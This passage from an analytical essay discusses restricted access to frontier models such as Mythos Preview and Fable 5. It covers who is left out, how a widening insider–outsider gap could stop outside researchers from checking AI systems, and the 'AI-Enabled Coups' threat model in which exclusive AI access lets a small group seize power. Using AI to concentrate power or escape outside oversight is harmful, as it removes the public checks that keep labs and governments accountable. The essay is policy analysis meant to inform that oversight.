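Organisations that run unusual software benefit much less. No partner is likely to examine a program that a small hospital commissioned 15 years ago. For that hospital, the head start mostly means that attackers will get a capable model before anyone has looked at the program's code.

### What the people left out lose

Excluding people does more harm than good if the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 is the usual example. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* notes that the feared harms never appeared, probably in part because people already had alternatives. Similarly, Stamos found no capabilities in Fable 5 that other public models lacked.

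The evidence for restricting Mythos Preview is much stronger than it was for GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about what people might do with fluent text, whereas in 2026 Anthropic could point to specific flaws in software that billions of people use, and the maintainers confirmed some of them by releasing fixes. That justifies restricting the model's cyber abilities, but not necessarily the rest of it. Fable 5's filters suited most users better than Glasswing did, because an accountant or a translator loses almost nothing when a lab blocks help with hacking.

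Security companies outside the programme lose more. If one of two competitors can offer customers a search by Mythos 5 and the other can't, the lab has affected which of them survives. Anthropic reduced this problem when it opened applications in October, and it also cut the price. Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after the free use ran out. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, so a small firm that passes the checks can afford about three times as much work.

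Safety researchers are also losing access, and their problem may grow. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post written in late June, describes a widening gap between what a lab's staff can use and what outsiders can. It gives five causes, in order of how serious the writer expects them to be:

1. The lab never releases its best models.
2. It releases them months after its staff start using them.
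3. Public versions have safeguards that staff can avoid.
4. Outsiders can't afford enough use, or run into limits on it.
5. Staff can fine-tune the models for their own work and outsiders can't.

Anthropic confirmed in August that its staff were using a model it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that they were using it heavily for programming and for producing data. The model improved on Mythos 5 by less than Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6.

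Several people who replied had already run into the safeguards that the writer thought would matter little. One researcher said that cyber filters had become a huge issue for their safety work. Another, at the research organisation Forethought, was blocked fairly often while reviewing documents and discussing strategy. Apollo Research didn't have a version of Fable 5 without the filters on AI research, whereas OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions. Security researchers can apply for exemptions from cyber filters, but one commenter knew of no similar programme for people who study AI itself.

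### How the gap could widen

A delay of three months matters more when models are improving faster. Let $U(T)$ be the number of times faster that people can do software research with the best model at time $T$ than with no AI. If outsiders always have the model from $\delta$ months earlier, the insiders' advantage is

$$\frac{U(T)}{U(T-\delta)}$$

This ratio stays the same under exponential growth. For example, if $U$ doubles every three months, outsiders who are three months behind always work at half the insiders' speed. The ratio rises only if each doubling takes less time than the one before, which could happen if AI increasingly speeds up its own development.

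The post illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI development:

| Date in the forecast | Speed-up with the newest model | With a model 3 months older | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | About 2 times | 1.4 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 9 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 20 times |

With a six-month delay, the advantage in May 2029 would be almost 190 times. These figures come from one speculative forecast, and the writer warns that they probably overstate the gap, because most outsiders work on subjects that AI speeds up less than software. But whatever the exact numbers, acceleration could turn a delay that is a minor nuisance now into one that prevents outside researchers from keeping up with the systems they are supposed to check.

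Anthropic has taken small steps that could narrow the gap. In what it calls an experiment, it now plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The post's writer expects public models to trail internal ones by three to six months, so two weeks is short by comparison, and outsiders get nothing to use during the wait.

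The pause on general release protects people from misuse, but the longer it lasts, the further the public falls behind Anthropic's staff and approved customers. A lab that delays a release could partly offset this by giving independent researchers early access, as it already does for companies with important software.

### Power over the list

The same gap could give a few people power over everyone else, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone trying to seize a country needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems could do those people's work, a small group would no longer need their consent. The authors list exclusive access as one danger, because the leaders of a lab or a government might use a system for cyberattacks, weapons design or political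 strategy that nobody else could match.

Publishing the weights would end exclusive access, but it would also give the model to criminals. Davidson and colleagues instead favour sharing powerful abilities with several independent institutions, so that each can check the others. Choosing who gets access is compatible with this approach. The danger is greatest when one organisation has the strongest model, decides alone who else may use it, and can keep both facts secret.

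By that standard, Glasswing was a modest risk. Its launch partners included Anthropic's competitors, and members used the model on Anthropic's terms for a defensive purpose. Anthropic named the launch partners, but its announcements gave only numbers for the other members. An unreleased model that only staff can use is more worrying, though Anthropic did disclose that Model 2 existed. Embedded evaluators help here too, since they could notice someone using a model for a purpose the company hadn't admitted to.

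Favouritism is a more immediate concern than a coup. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and both were launch partners. They also run a large share of the world's computing, so leaving them out would have made the programme much less useful. An outsider can't tell from the list of partners how much each of these facts influenced the choice. Anthropic suggested in April that it might eventually be best for an independent body to run this kind of work, which would remove some of the suspicion of favouritism.

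A government has a better claim than a company to decide who may use a dangerous technology, because voters can remove it and courts can review its actions. Those checks are weak when the criteria are secret. The administration that approved OpenAI's customers was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military's use of Claude. A company that had sided with Anthropic might reasonably have wondered whether this would affect its chances of approval. No public evidence shows that siding with Anthropic affected approvals, but without published criteria, neither such a company nor a court could easily find out.

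Thieves could use a published list of names to choose which organisations to attack. A selector could instead publish the criteria and the number of approvals and refusals, give each rejected applicant a reason, and let an outside auditor see the full list. Amodei's proposals for legislation don't yet include these measures. Lotz lists the proposals' five subjects as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and the pace of development. A law on those subjects could make labs test their models much more carefully without settling who gets to use them first.
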